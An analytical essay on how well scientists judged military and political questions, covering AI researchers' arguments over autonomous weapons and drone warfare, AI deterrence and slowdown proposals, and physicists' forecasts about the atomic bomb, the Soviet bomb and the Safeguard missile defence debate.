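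Ganascia and colleagues began with the word "autonomous". A guided missile that locks on to a target already acts without a human for part of its flight, so they preferred to ask which functions a weapon automates. Recognising a tank or a radar station by its signature is fairly easy, but recognising an enemy fighter who wears no uniform is much harder. If people cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war in a set of photographs, nobody can use those photographs to train a machine to do it. They concluded that such difficulties would delay the weapons the letter's signatories feared, "perhaps indefinitely".

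Critics found a tension between predicting an arms race in autonomous weapons and predicting that the weapons will spread as widely as Kalashnikovs. If only major powers can afford to develop them, they will probably be too expensive for poor countries and terrorists. Nuclear weapons, for instance, started an arms race, but only a few countries have acquired them.

### Who was right about the technology

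When Russell prepared to address a UN meeting in Geneva in 2015, he found that people disagreed widely about how soon someone could develop autonomous weapons. Arms control organisations and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners said within 20 to 30 years. His colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was probably already achievable in some scenarios.

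The roboticists were much closer to being right. In 2017 a Turkish manufacturer revealed the Kargu, a drone that later grew to the size of a dinner plate and carries about three pounds of explosive. Russell told a House of Lords committee that the manufacturer originally advertised autonomous hits on human targets using face recognition. That November, the Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

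Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Kargu drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Turkey denies that the weapon was ever autonomous, so the case is unsettled. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a later example, Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target. It reportedly includes autonomous targeting and has been widely used in Ukraine.

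Ganascia and colleagues were too sceptical partly because they considered a different weapon from the one in the letter. They doubted that anyone could soon build a machine that obeys the laws of war. The letter warned about machines that kill, and a warlord does not need a machine that can tell civilians from soldiers. Ganascia and colleagues themselves observe that people who fight dirty wars may not care much about precision.

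Later developments have also weakened Ganascia and colleagues' argument about cost. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list military AI systems from Turkey, Iran, Ukraine and Estonia, as well as the United States, Russia and China. Smaller countries could develop these systems because civilian industry had already done much of the expensive research. Ganascia and colleagues had noticed that information technology companies were ahead of the arms industry, but did not conclude that this would help smaller countries develop military AI.

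The critics were also writing about a neighbouring field, and they made a further mistake about policy. They wrote that the Defense Department had adopted a ten-year moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2012, which made the call for a ban look redundant. The directive they cite, which Scharre worked on, requires senior officials to review such weapons but does not forbid them.

### Why armies moved slowly

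The researchers were less accurate about how soon armies would use what engineers could build. Russell argued that a weapon is easier to design than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, whereas a weapon that works 80% of the time is adequate by military standards. If failure were a concern, he added, an army could send three. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the three works is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Engineers can often assume that failures are independent, but an enemy looks for one defence that works against every copy, such as a net across a street that stops all three.

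The figure of 80% also leaves out what happens in the other 20%. Russell later told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that most people in the AI community were surprised by how slowly countries were introducing autonomous weapons (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He attributed part of the delay to caution about the law.

A member of the committee asked Russell about a drone strike on a wedding in Afghanistan. He replied that a commander who authorises such a strike in good faith has made a mistake, whereas one who launches a machine known to be incapable of telling civilians from soldiers has deliberately chosen an indiscriminate weapon. The second commander is in a different legal position, which worried the American officials Russell met. The researchers had not expected this caution to slow things down so much, but a military lawyer might have.

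Armies also tend to automate one task at a time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre describes militaries automating the steps of finding targets, processing them and presenting them to decision-makers. There may never be a day when a general decides to adopt autonomous weapons, just as drivers have acquired automatic braking and lane-keeping without buying a fully self-driving car.

*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 even activists against the weapons said drones able to strike independently had appeared only in select instances. The letter had predicted only that deployment would be feasible within years. That was correct, but a reader who took it to mean that robot armies were imminent would have been wrong.

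### Scharre and Russell on "Slaughterbots"

Russell and the Future of Life Institute released a short film called *Slaughterbots* in November 2017. In it, an arms company's chief executive demonstrates a tiny quadcopter that recognises a face, flies to the person's head and fires a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones against the US Congress and student activists. Russell wanted to replace the public's image of the Terminator with something more realistic. He says many of his AI colleagues took the executive's sales pitch for a real one. In 2018 Swiss government researchers tested a three-gram charge on a model head and found that a person would have little chance of surviving.

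Scharre replied the next month. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) gives his verdict that the film "works great" as propaganda but fails as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology exists and attacked four assumptions that the film makes about people and institutions:

1. governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction;
2. no effective defences exist against them;
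3. governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
4. terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Russell, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn answered in January 2018. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reprints long extracts of their reply.

Russell and his co-authors pointed out that the United States was already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small drone designed to kill people, though a human still had to guide each one. They predicted that production would "ramp up dramatically" once autonomy let a single operator launch thousands. They also cited a test in which three American fighter jets released 103 unarmed drones, and said it was hard to see why anyone would need so many just for reconnaissance.

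They were right that small drones would transform the battlefield. By March 2025 drones were causing about 70% of all casualties in Ukraine, according to a report cited in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025). But the increase began without autonomy. Russell told the Lords in 2023 that human pilots in Ukraine were using drones to drop grenades into trenches and direct artillery. Both armies have also used drones mainly against each other, not to exterminate a population. Scharre's doubt that governments would build small drones as weapons of mass destruction has held up so far, but anyone who took it as a reason to expect little from them would have been badly misled.

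Scharre called the film's claim that people could not defend themselves a "farce". The American government was working on ways to shoot down, jam and ensnare small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. The reply cited the Blitz. The British had every reason to stop German bombers in 1940 and 1941, but after nine months and 40,000 sorties their countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, less than at the start.

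The nine months of the Blitz show that defences can take a long time to catch up, but not that they never do. In Ukraine each side keeps finding ways to counter the other's weapons. Jamming the radio link defeats an ordinary piloted drone, so Russia introduced drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which cannot be jammed. Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) describes a Ukrainian prototype that spins a long razor wire to cut the fibres on the ground. The article expresses doubt that the device is practical, and its subtitle adds that every countermeasure is beatable too.

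Scharre was right that enemies adapt, which the film left out. But soldiers in Ukraine know about nets and jammers, and drones still caused most of the casualties. A defence that works against one model of drone in one place is far from enough to protect a whole city. The use of fibre-optic cable also shows that technology doesn't always develop in the expected direction. Russell and his co-authors had described an American programme that would make drones more autonomous so they could keep fighting when radio contact broke, whereas the Russians got round the same problem by connecting drones to a very long cable.

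**Keeping weapons from terrorists.** The reply argued that autonomous micro-drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles, and that the Islamic State group's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could probably buy millions of them on the black market. That would require a low price, since two million drones at $1,000 each would have used up the entire budget. When Russell spoke to the Lords, he imagined a price as low as a landmine's, about £6, at which a million drones would cost £6 million. But prices like that require factories, so a terrorist group could buy the drones on the black market only if somebody had first made them in bulk.

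Scharre and Russell were closer on this point than their headlines suggest. Scharre conceded that nobody can stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell told the Lords that the Islamic State could buy and convert civilian drones, as it had done, but could not have run a factory producing millions of them undetected under a ban. He added that human pilots would work better at a small scale anyway. Both men therefore expected improvised attacks, but they disagreed about whether governments would build and then lose control of something much larger. Russell's example of Libya partly supports his pessimism, because the Kargu drones arrived there during a complete UN arms embargo.

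In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) made a testable prediction about large coordinated attacks by non-state groups. Armed groups had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He expected more such attacks, on a larger scale, with more autonomy and eventually with swarms, but he did not expect non-state groups to reach a scale that anyone could reasonably call mass destruction.

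No terrorist group has yet carried out an attack like those in the film. This favours Scharre only modestly, because the film set no date and Russell described mass destruction as the endpoint of an arms race. At least one security commentator also disagreed with Scharre at the time, writing in Lawfare, a national security publication, that the weapons would be easy to mass-produce and were "a real threat today".

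Military knowledge mattered a great deal in this exchange, because it helped Scharre see that the film had skipped the defenders, the supply chain and the difficulty of organising an attack. But Russell's side noticed that officials' claim that autonomous weapons keep "our soldiers" out of harm's way holds only while the enemy has none. Defence planners often neglect this, a mistake Russell calls the sole ownership fallacy. Ukraine, where both armies use drones, illustrates this well.

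### What happened in Geneva

Russell is frank about his diplomatic mistakes. He went to the 2015 meeting expecting, "in my naïveté", to steer the discussion in a sensible direction, but soon found that the merits of an argument are secondary in arms control and can even hurt a cause. He therefore appealed to national self-interest. He argued that the great powers had the most to lose, because small drones would give weaker states and armed groups a cheap means of mass destruction. A million could fit in a shipping container, and nobody would have to supervise each one.

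The speech made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela. It displeased the Americans and the British, and he suspects this was because they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy who developed the same weapons. He had a precedent for expecting better, since American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap weapons of mass extermination, and Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969. But a government gives up a weapon more readily if it thinks it can win without it.

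Later Russell tried a different approach. In 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house, including people with backgrounds in the military, arms control and diplomacy. They considered banning only small antipersonnel weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. This could prevent swarms while letting the great powers keep developing autonomous submarines and aircraft. Governments had set a similar limit in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams.

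Russell thinks the proposal would be better than nothing, but fears that it would legitimise machines that decide whom to kill and that manufacturers would keep pushing the limit. Unlike the 2015 letter, the proposal takes the great powers' interests into account. It also came from a group with mixed expertise, which is what Ballantyne recommends for people who have to work outside their own field.

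The latest round of talks ended on November 21, 2026. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The states agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether they would be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

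The result fits the critics' view that states with advanced weapons resist giving them up. But it does not show that the scientists were especially naive, because the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and about 100 governments wanted the same thing, and professional diplomats did not get it either. Scharre's claim that a ban would not work remains untested, since there is still no ban.

The procedure explains part of the failure. The treaty that governs these talks has 128 member states, and any one of them can block a decision. If each state independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. States do not decide independently, but the calculation shows why drafts become weak. In 2022 Russell expected the issue to move to the UN General Assembly, which does not need unanimity and which had adopted the nuclear test ban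 in 1996 after another forum failed to adopt it. Some former military officials now also say that states should consider a process outside the current talks.

### Definitions and verification

Military experience could not tell the diplomats how to define an autonomous weapon. After the first letter, CNAS (2015) said that states would first have to agree on a definition. At that year's UN meeting, some participants thought such weapons already existed, while Britain said they "do not and may never" exist.

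Russell told the Lords that, to an AI researcher, a weapon is autonomous if it chooses its own targets, in the same way that a chess program chooses its own moves. The British definition instead required a machine to understand "higher-level intent" and treated anything that followed identifiable rules as merely automated. Britain could therefore promise never to build autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon that was likely to exist. This may have been confusion or clever drafting, and it takes some knowledge of AI to notice either.

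Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. They say that defence officials led the first efforts to regulate military AI with little technical advice, and that armed forces themselves worry about lacking AI expertise. Definitions that demand "full autonomy" or superhuman learning leave out most of the systems that armies use. They would apply special oversight to any system that meets two criteria:

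- it needs machine learning to function, in a way that brings risks specific to AI, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings;
- it helps to select targets or advises on lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a human supervises it.

A loitering drone that switches between human and machine control would qualify, and so would software that only advises a commander. The team includes Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, so the argument does not come only from computer scientists. It supports giving AI researchers a place in the negotiations, but not deferring to them on whether states will sign.

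The charge of naivety fits Russell least well on verification. He spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty, which gave him contributory expertise in a part of arms control. He told the Lords that trying to contain the spread of software would probably be futile, so a ban should apply to the physical weapons. Inspectors could watch for mass production and the diversion of civilian parts, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

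The committee's chair pointed out to Russell that two drones may be identical except for their code. An owner could also pass an inspection and install new code the next day. Russell proposed that a treaty require a physical gap between the computer on a human-piloted weapon and the circuits that fire it, so that changing the software would not be enough to make the weapon autonomous. States might still reject the idea or cheat, but he had clearly thought about how they would cheat.

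### Deterrence and slowing down

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes claims about how states would behave, which are harder to check. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a government that saw a rival about to gain sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres, and that fear of sabotage would discourage everyone from seeking such control. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

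AI researchers can say whether wrecking a data centre would set a project back by a week or a year. They can also help work out what a data centre is computing, which is hard to tell from outside. The other questions need people who study deterrence. A threat works only if the other side knows what would trigger it, and an AI project may not produce anything as unmistakable as a first nuclear test. A government whose data centre has just been bombed must also decide whether it is at war, and knowing about machine learning doesn't help predict what it will decide. Schmidt chaired a US commission on AI and national security, so the group knew something about these matters, but the proposal depends on how frightened leaders would react in a situation nobody has been in.

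Amodei's call in September 2026 for slower development faces a version of Russell's verification problem. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, the physical counterparts of drones and factories. But the same chips can run an approved model and train a forbidden one on the same day, and there is no obvious equivalent of cutting the wire to the firing circuit. Computer engineers are the right people to work on this problem.

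Diplomats and intelligence services are better placed to judge whether China would agree to a slowdown and what the United States would do if it suspected cheating. Trump's point about China concerns whether it would agree, and even a perfect inspection system would not resolve his objection if Beijing refused to sign. His objection is much weaker against a slowdown that binds both countries than against one that the United States adopts alone. The talks in Geneva are a reason to expect slow progress, since more than a decade of discussion has not produced binding rules even for weapons that few armies have adopted.

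### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over limits on military use is partly about knowledge and partly about authority. The company refused to let its Claude models power fully autonomous weapons or be used for mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

The case for the limit on weapons rests partly on a claim about reliability, and the makers of a model know things about its reliability that its buyers do not. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting system that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Russell described experiments in which people made nearly invisible changes to the surface of a plastic turtle and caused a program to classify it as a rifle. An officer who has only seen a system perform well in exercises may not expect such failures. But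 the officer knows what a battlefield is like and how often tired soldiers misidentify targets, which is the fair comparison for the system's errors. Judging the claim requires evidence from both the makers and the officer.

Even with an agreed error rate, somebody would still have to decide whether it was acceptable. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officers who answer to them make that decision, within the law. Their authority to make it is not evidence that a weapon works, but Amodei does not gain that authority by knowing more about neural networks. His company can decline to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous, which is a supplier's choice and not a military judgement.

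Not all senior officers want machines to decide whether to kill. In 2017 Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life.

The limit on surveillance is different, because a perfectly reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective without making it less objectionable. Neither Anthropic's engineers nor generals have more standing than other citizens to decide whether such surveillance is acceptable.

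## How nuclear physicists' political and military judgements turned out

Most of what AI researchers predict about governments is too recent to check. The physicists who built the atomic bomb made similar predictions in the 1940s, long enough ago to see how they turned out. Many of these predictions survive in secret memoranda that the physicists wrote before anyone knew the outcome. Statesmen and generals with long experience of war disagreed with them at the time, so there is a record for both sides.

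### Bohr's appeal for openness

In early 1943 Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who worked out the first quantum theory of the atom, turned down a British invitation to join wartime research because he wrongly thought no one could build an atomic bomb before the war ended (Aaserud, *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, 2006). He changed his mind that autumn, after he escaped from occupied Denmark and learned in London how much the Americans had already built.

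In his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) published the memorandum about the atomic bomb that he had written for President Roosevelt in July 1944. He argued that any American lead would be temporary, and that a secret competition would leave everyone in permanent danger. To prevent one, countries would have to be open about their industry and military preparations, and he argued that none would agree to this without security in return. He wanted the Western allies to approach the Soviet Union early, because he thought an offer made after the bomb was ready might look like coercion. He added that only statesmen could judge "the actual political possibilities".

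Winston Churchill saw Bohr on May 16, 1944, three weeks before D-Day. Churchill and his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, bickered, and Bohr hardly got to speak. According to *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball, 2007), Churchill told him to stop worrying, since the new bomb would just be bigger than existing ones and involved "no difference in the principles of war". Roosevelt was friendlier when he met Bohr in August. But in September the two leaders initialled a secret note, the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). In it they rejected the idea of telling the world about the project with a view to international control, and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

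J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, thought they had rejected something Bohr never proposed. In lectures later printed in The New York Review of Books, he explained that Bohr wanted a private conversation with Stalin, and a public announcement only if that went well.

Bohr was right that the wartime alliance would break down and an arms race would follow. Churchill's remark about the principles of war was a judgement about an unfamiliar technology, and he was badly wrong. In the 1950s he came to fear the hydrogen bomb. Secrecy about the project also achieved less than he hoped. Kimball notes that Roosevelt knew by September 1943 that Soviet spies had penetrated it.

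Bohr's record on the remedy is weaker. By March 1945 he was writing that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once the powers had thought through the consequences of refusing, a very confident forecast from someone who had deferred to statesmen the year before. In 1946 the United States proposed international control in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections. Bohr could fairly say that nobody had tried his version, which depended on talking to Stalin before the bomb existed, but it might have failed too. Kimball, who is otherwise very critical of the two leaders, points out that telling the Soviets about the bomb and then refusing to share the details would not have calmed Stalin's suspicions.

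### Two committees of physicists disagree

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote to the government about the atomic bomb's political consequences. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they said that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, but felt obliged to speak because they had known for years about a danger that other people were unaware of.

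The Franck Report recommended against using the bomb on Japan without warning. It argued that if international control was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it required, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. If control was impossible, an arms race would begin as soon as the world saw the bomb, so it was better to reveal nothing and extend the American lead.

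Five days later, the four physicists on the government's Scientific Panel, including Oppenheimer, gave the opposite advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In the next paragraph, they said they could claim no "special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that atomic power raised. The committee they advised agreed on June 21, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

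Both groups understood nuclear physics. Their disagreement was about what would make Japan surrender and how other governments would react. Someone told only that "the physicists" favoured one course would have learned very little. Both groups also gave the kind of disclaimer that Gerken recommends, and then made firm recommendations on the subjects they had disclaimed. The panel did so again in a letter of August 17, in which Compton and colleagues told the Secretary of War that the nation's safety could rest only on making future wars impossible.

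Officials followed only some of the panel's advice. The panel had also wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman mentioned to Stalin in passing that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

Franck's committee correctly predicted that the United States could not keep the science secret for more than a few years, and that the Soviet Union would probably find uranium on its own enormous territory. The committee was also right that an arms race would follow the first use of the bomb.

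They were less reliable on other points, including the power of the bombs. They expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, but the first test, five weeks later, was about that powerful. The Chicago group did not design the bombs, so General Groves, who was in charge of the project, was better informed. His *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) had put the yield at 5,000 to 20,000 tons in April, with perhaps 100,000 tons possible eventually. His long-term estimate was also too low, since the United States tested a hydrogen bomb of 15 million tons in 1954.

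Franck and colleagues did not think that a larger arsenal would keep the United States safe, since an enemy who expected to be outgunned would be tempted to strike first. They concluded that without international control the only effective protection was to disperse the country's industry and city populations. They judged this feasible on the basis that the United States covered about six million square miles, but the 48 states of the time covered only about three million. They also doubted that the American public would support using the bomb first if people understood its effects. In August 1945, 85% of Americans polled by Gallup approved of the bombings, although few yet knew much about radiation.

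### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The physicists' best-known success is their forecast of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The historian Michael Gordin collected the estimates Americans made at the time in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the source of most of those below. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, gave his estimate in an August 1945 news report, *Knowledge of Bomb Can Be Acquired in Five Years*.

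| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American head start | 1948–49 |
| James Chadwick | August 1945 | Within five years, for any industrial nation with the materials | By 1950 |
| Leslie Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–65 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About six years | 1951 |
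| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps two years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least four years, and possibly not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

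The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. The estimates by Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were off by about two years, and the one Groves gave in November 1945 was off by 11 to 16. His view had changed little by June 1948, when, according to War on the Rocks, he wrote in a magazine that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints in 1945.

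Gordin argues that the scientists' forecasts came closer than General Groves's because they paid less attention to the industrial obstacles, not because they understood the matter better. Groves knew that the physics was fairly easy, but he was an engineer who had built the Pentagon, and he thought the industrial effort would defeat a country ruined by war. He also knew that the Western allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, which was a secret from most forecasters. Shortages of uranium and industrial capacity did slow the Soviets more than anything else. Stalin overcame these obstacles because he could seize factories from Eastern Europe and force an impoverished population to pay for the project. Neither Groves nor the scientists had allowed for that.

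Scientists with access to more secrets did worse at predicting when the Soviets would have a bomb. Oppenheimer, for example, wrote in 1948 that they would not have one "for a long time to come", which he later called "a bad guess".

Gordin also warns against reading too much into agreement on "five years". Forecasters rarely said whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a bomb that could reach the United States. People who said five years in 1945 were often still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Predictions of "AGI in five years" may likewise refer to different things, so a listener should check what each forecaster means before concluding that they agree.

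### World government and Snow's certainty

After the war many scientists said that only a new political order could prevent nuclear war. Franck's committee had written that protection could "only come from the political organization of the world", although it allowed that a treaty against an arms race might work in the meantime. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Albert Einstein called for a world government. In 1946 Bethe, Seitz and other scientists contributed to a popular book called *One World or None*.

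There is no world government, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. This counts against the claim that only a world government could prevent nuclear war. It is weaker evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2% every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be about 19%. At 0.5% a year, it would be about 67%. This record makes the lower figure more plausible but does not rule out the higher one.

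C. P. Snow, who trained as a physicist before becoming a novelist and civil servant, made a prediction that is easier to check. In December 1960 he told a meeting of American scientists that without an agreement to limit nuclear arms, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty, reasoning statistically that if enough countries have enough weapons, an accident or an act of madness will eventually set one off.

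Snow was right about China, which tested a bomb in 1964, but wrong about the explosions. His defenders can say that his prediction was conditional and that the nuclear powers agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, but those powers kept building weapons. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs did crash in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion.

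Snow's mistake was to go from "eventually" to "within ten years". That step requires a yearly rate, and he had no data to estimate one. Even if "certainty" meant only 95%, that implies a risk of about 26% a year. A listener who knew no physics or diplomacy could have asked where that figure came from.

### Morgenthau and Niebuhr

Time's *Crackdown* described the atomic scientists as "evangelically sure that something must be done" but at a loss about what to do and how. Two scholars explained why this might happen to intelligent people.

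In *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946), Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations, criticised a long tradition of liberal thought, of which scientists were only one example. A problem in physics has a solution that is correct for everybody, and finding it ends the problem. Morgenthau thought that people who treat politics in this way come to see war as the result of ignorance or badly designed institutions. But states often want incompatible things, and people want power over one another, so better information need not bring them closer to agreement. Statesmen have to use judgement to manage such conflicts as they arise. On this view, Bohr was wrong to think that governments would cooperate once they understood the danger. The American and Soviet governments could both understand it and still each fear that the other would cheat.

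The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made a more specific objection in a 1949 essay, *The Illusion of World Government*. He argued that nobody can create a government by decree, because people obey a government only if they already form a community, and that a government can do little to create that community. He replied to advocates of world government who hoped fear of the bomb would unite people that peoples had often united out of fear of a common enemy, but never out of fear of each other.

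This was a good answer to the scientists' proposals, and events so far have been consistent with it. It was irrelevant to their warning about Soviet capabilities, which was correct. The critics also thought the danger was real. In his 1948 textbook, *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau concluded that permanent peace required a world state and that the conditions for one did not exist. He agreed with Einstein that a world state was needed, but not that it was achievable.

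### The Oppenheimer board and Wohlstetter's essay

In 1954 a three-member government board considered whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. In 1949 he had chaired the committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, for technical, military and moral reasons. The board found him loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The only scientist on the board, the chemist Ward Evans, dissented.

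The majority said that officials should be cautious about a specialist's advice on moral, military and political questions, especially when his prestige gives it undue weight. That is sensible, and close to what DiPaolo says about experts who abuse their authority. But the majority also said that officials should be certain such an adviser genuinely believed the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces. This tested whether Oppenheimer agreed with a policy. A military strategist who had spent his life on the subject and favoured a smaller arsenal would have failed too. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision to remove Oppenheimer's clearance, citing the unfairness of the process.

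Albert Wohlstetter made the objection more carefully in *Scientists, Seers and Strategy* (*Foreign Affairs*, 1963), an early version of the complaint about epistemic trespassing. He argued that physicists who had helped to build weapons were claiming authority on a different subject, how to deploy and limit them. The right choice of forces depends on what they cost, how they might break down in use and how an intelligent enemy would respond. Studying physics does not teach these things. People can investigate them systematically, but Wohlstetter complained that prominent scientists often pronounced on them without doing so.

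Wohlstetter was himself working outside his original field, since he had trained as a mathematical logician. His defence would be that he had done the relevant work, having led studies in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how vulnerable American bomber bases were to surprise attack. By this standard, a physicist who does similar work also deserves a hearing, and several of his opponents in the next dispute had done such work.

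### How many missiles would survive?

In March 1969 President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of radars and interceptor missiles to protect the country's Minuteman missiles from a Soviet attack. The country had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. The Soviets would have no reason to strike first if enough of these missiles could survive the attack and hit back.

The two sides disagreed about how many would survive without a defence. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon official then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the Senate that at worst a quarter would. Wohlstetter said 5%. That May, the New Zealand Press Association's *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* reported that John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, had said that by 1975 "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 might survive.

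The administration expected the Soviets to have 420 large SS-9 missiles by the mid-1970s, each with three warheads that could fly to separate targets, for a total of 1,260 warheads against 1,000 silos. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told senators that the rival calculations differed only in their assumptions about the warheads' accuracy and reliability, the strength of the silos and how the Soviets would assign targets. According to Time's *An ABM Primer*, Wohlstetter complained that Rathjens had overestimated the silos' resistance to blast by two-thirds.

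The most important assumption about targets was "reprogramming", in which an attacker who can tell which missiles have failed replaces them with others held in reserve. To see how much this matters, suppose that 80% of warheads work and that a working warhead destroys its silo 95% of the time. These are round numbers for a simplified example, not either man's inputs.

- **Without replacements**, the attacker sends one warhead to each silo and a second to 260 of them. A silo attacked once survives with a probability of 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.24, and a silo attacked twice with a probability of 0.24², or about 0.058. The expected number of survivors is (740 × 0.24) + (260 × 0.058), or about 193, which is 19% of the force.
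- **With perfect replacement**, the attacker needs 1,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1,250 warheads to put a working one on every silo, and has just enough. Only 5% of the missiles survive.

If the silos are stronger and a working warhead destroys one only 85% of the time, the results become 26% and 15%. Two assumptions can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between Rathjens and Wohlstetter, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

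Opponents of Safeguard thought that no sane planner would stake his country's survival on reprogramming. Its supporters thought it prudent to assume that the Soviets could do whatever Americans could. The dispute was partly about Soviet engineering six years in the future and partly about how cautious Soviet leaders were, so neither physics nor mathematics could settle it.

Rathjens considered the calculation secondary. He told the Senate that Minuteman would become vulnerable sometime in the 1970s, and that Safeguard would do very little about it. The system depended on a few large, expensive radars, which the Soviets could attack first, and it would help only against a narrow range of threats. The administration projected that the Soviets would add 50 SS-9s a year, or 150 warheads, so a defence that could stop 150 warheads would delay Minuteman's vulnerability by about a year.

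The Pentagon's use of outside experts was also in dispute. Foster cited a committee's report as showing that the Safeguard equipment would do what the department wanted. *Invoking the Experts*, a history of the affair, records that the physicist Sidney Drell, a member of the committee, said Foster had attributed recommendations to the committee that it had not made.

The Senate approved Safeguard by a single vote, but the opponents' judgements held up well. In 1970 the Pentagon conceded that the threat could turn out "considerably larger than the Safeguard defense is designed to handle" and began work on smaller radars. The Soviets stopped at about 300 SS-9s and did not test independently guided warheads until 1973. In 1975 Congress voted to shut the only finished Safeguard site, the same year it became fully operational. Wohlstetter's fear was more premature than foolish, because more accurate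 Soviet missiles did threaten Minuteman a few years later.

### The inquiry of 1971

Wohlstetter thought his opponents had behaved unprofessionally. In November 1969 he asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), of which he was a member, to investigate them. Operations research uses mathematics to analyse decisions and grew out of military planning in the Second World War. The society published the findings of its six-person committee in September 1971. The committee largely supported Wohlstetter and condemned the testimony of Rathjens and several colleagues. According to *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (Eggert, 1971), it called their testimony "inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error".

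Some of the criticism was justified. Rathjens admitted that he had wrongly accused Wohlstetter of assuming that the Soviets could replace every failed missile, when Wohlstetter had apparently assumed that they could not replace 15% of the failures. Correcting this mistake raises the proportion of survivors in the simplified example above from 5% to about 8%, which accounts for little of the disagreement.

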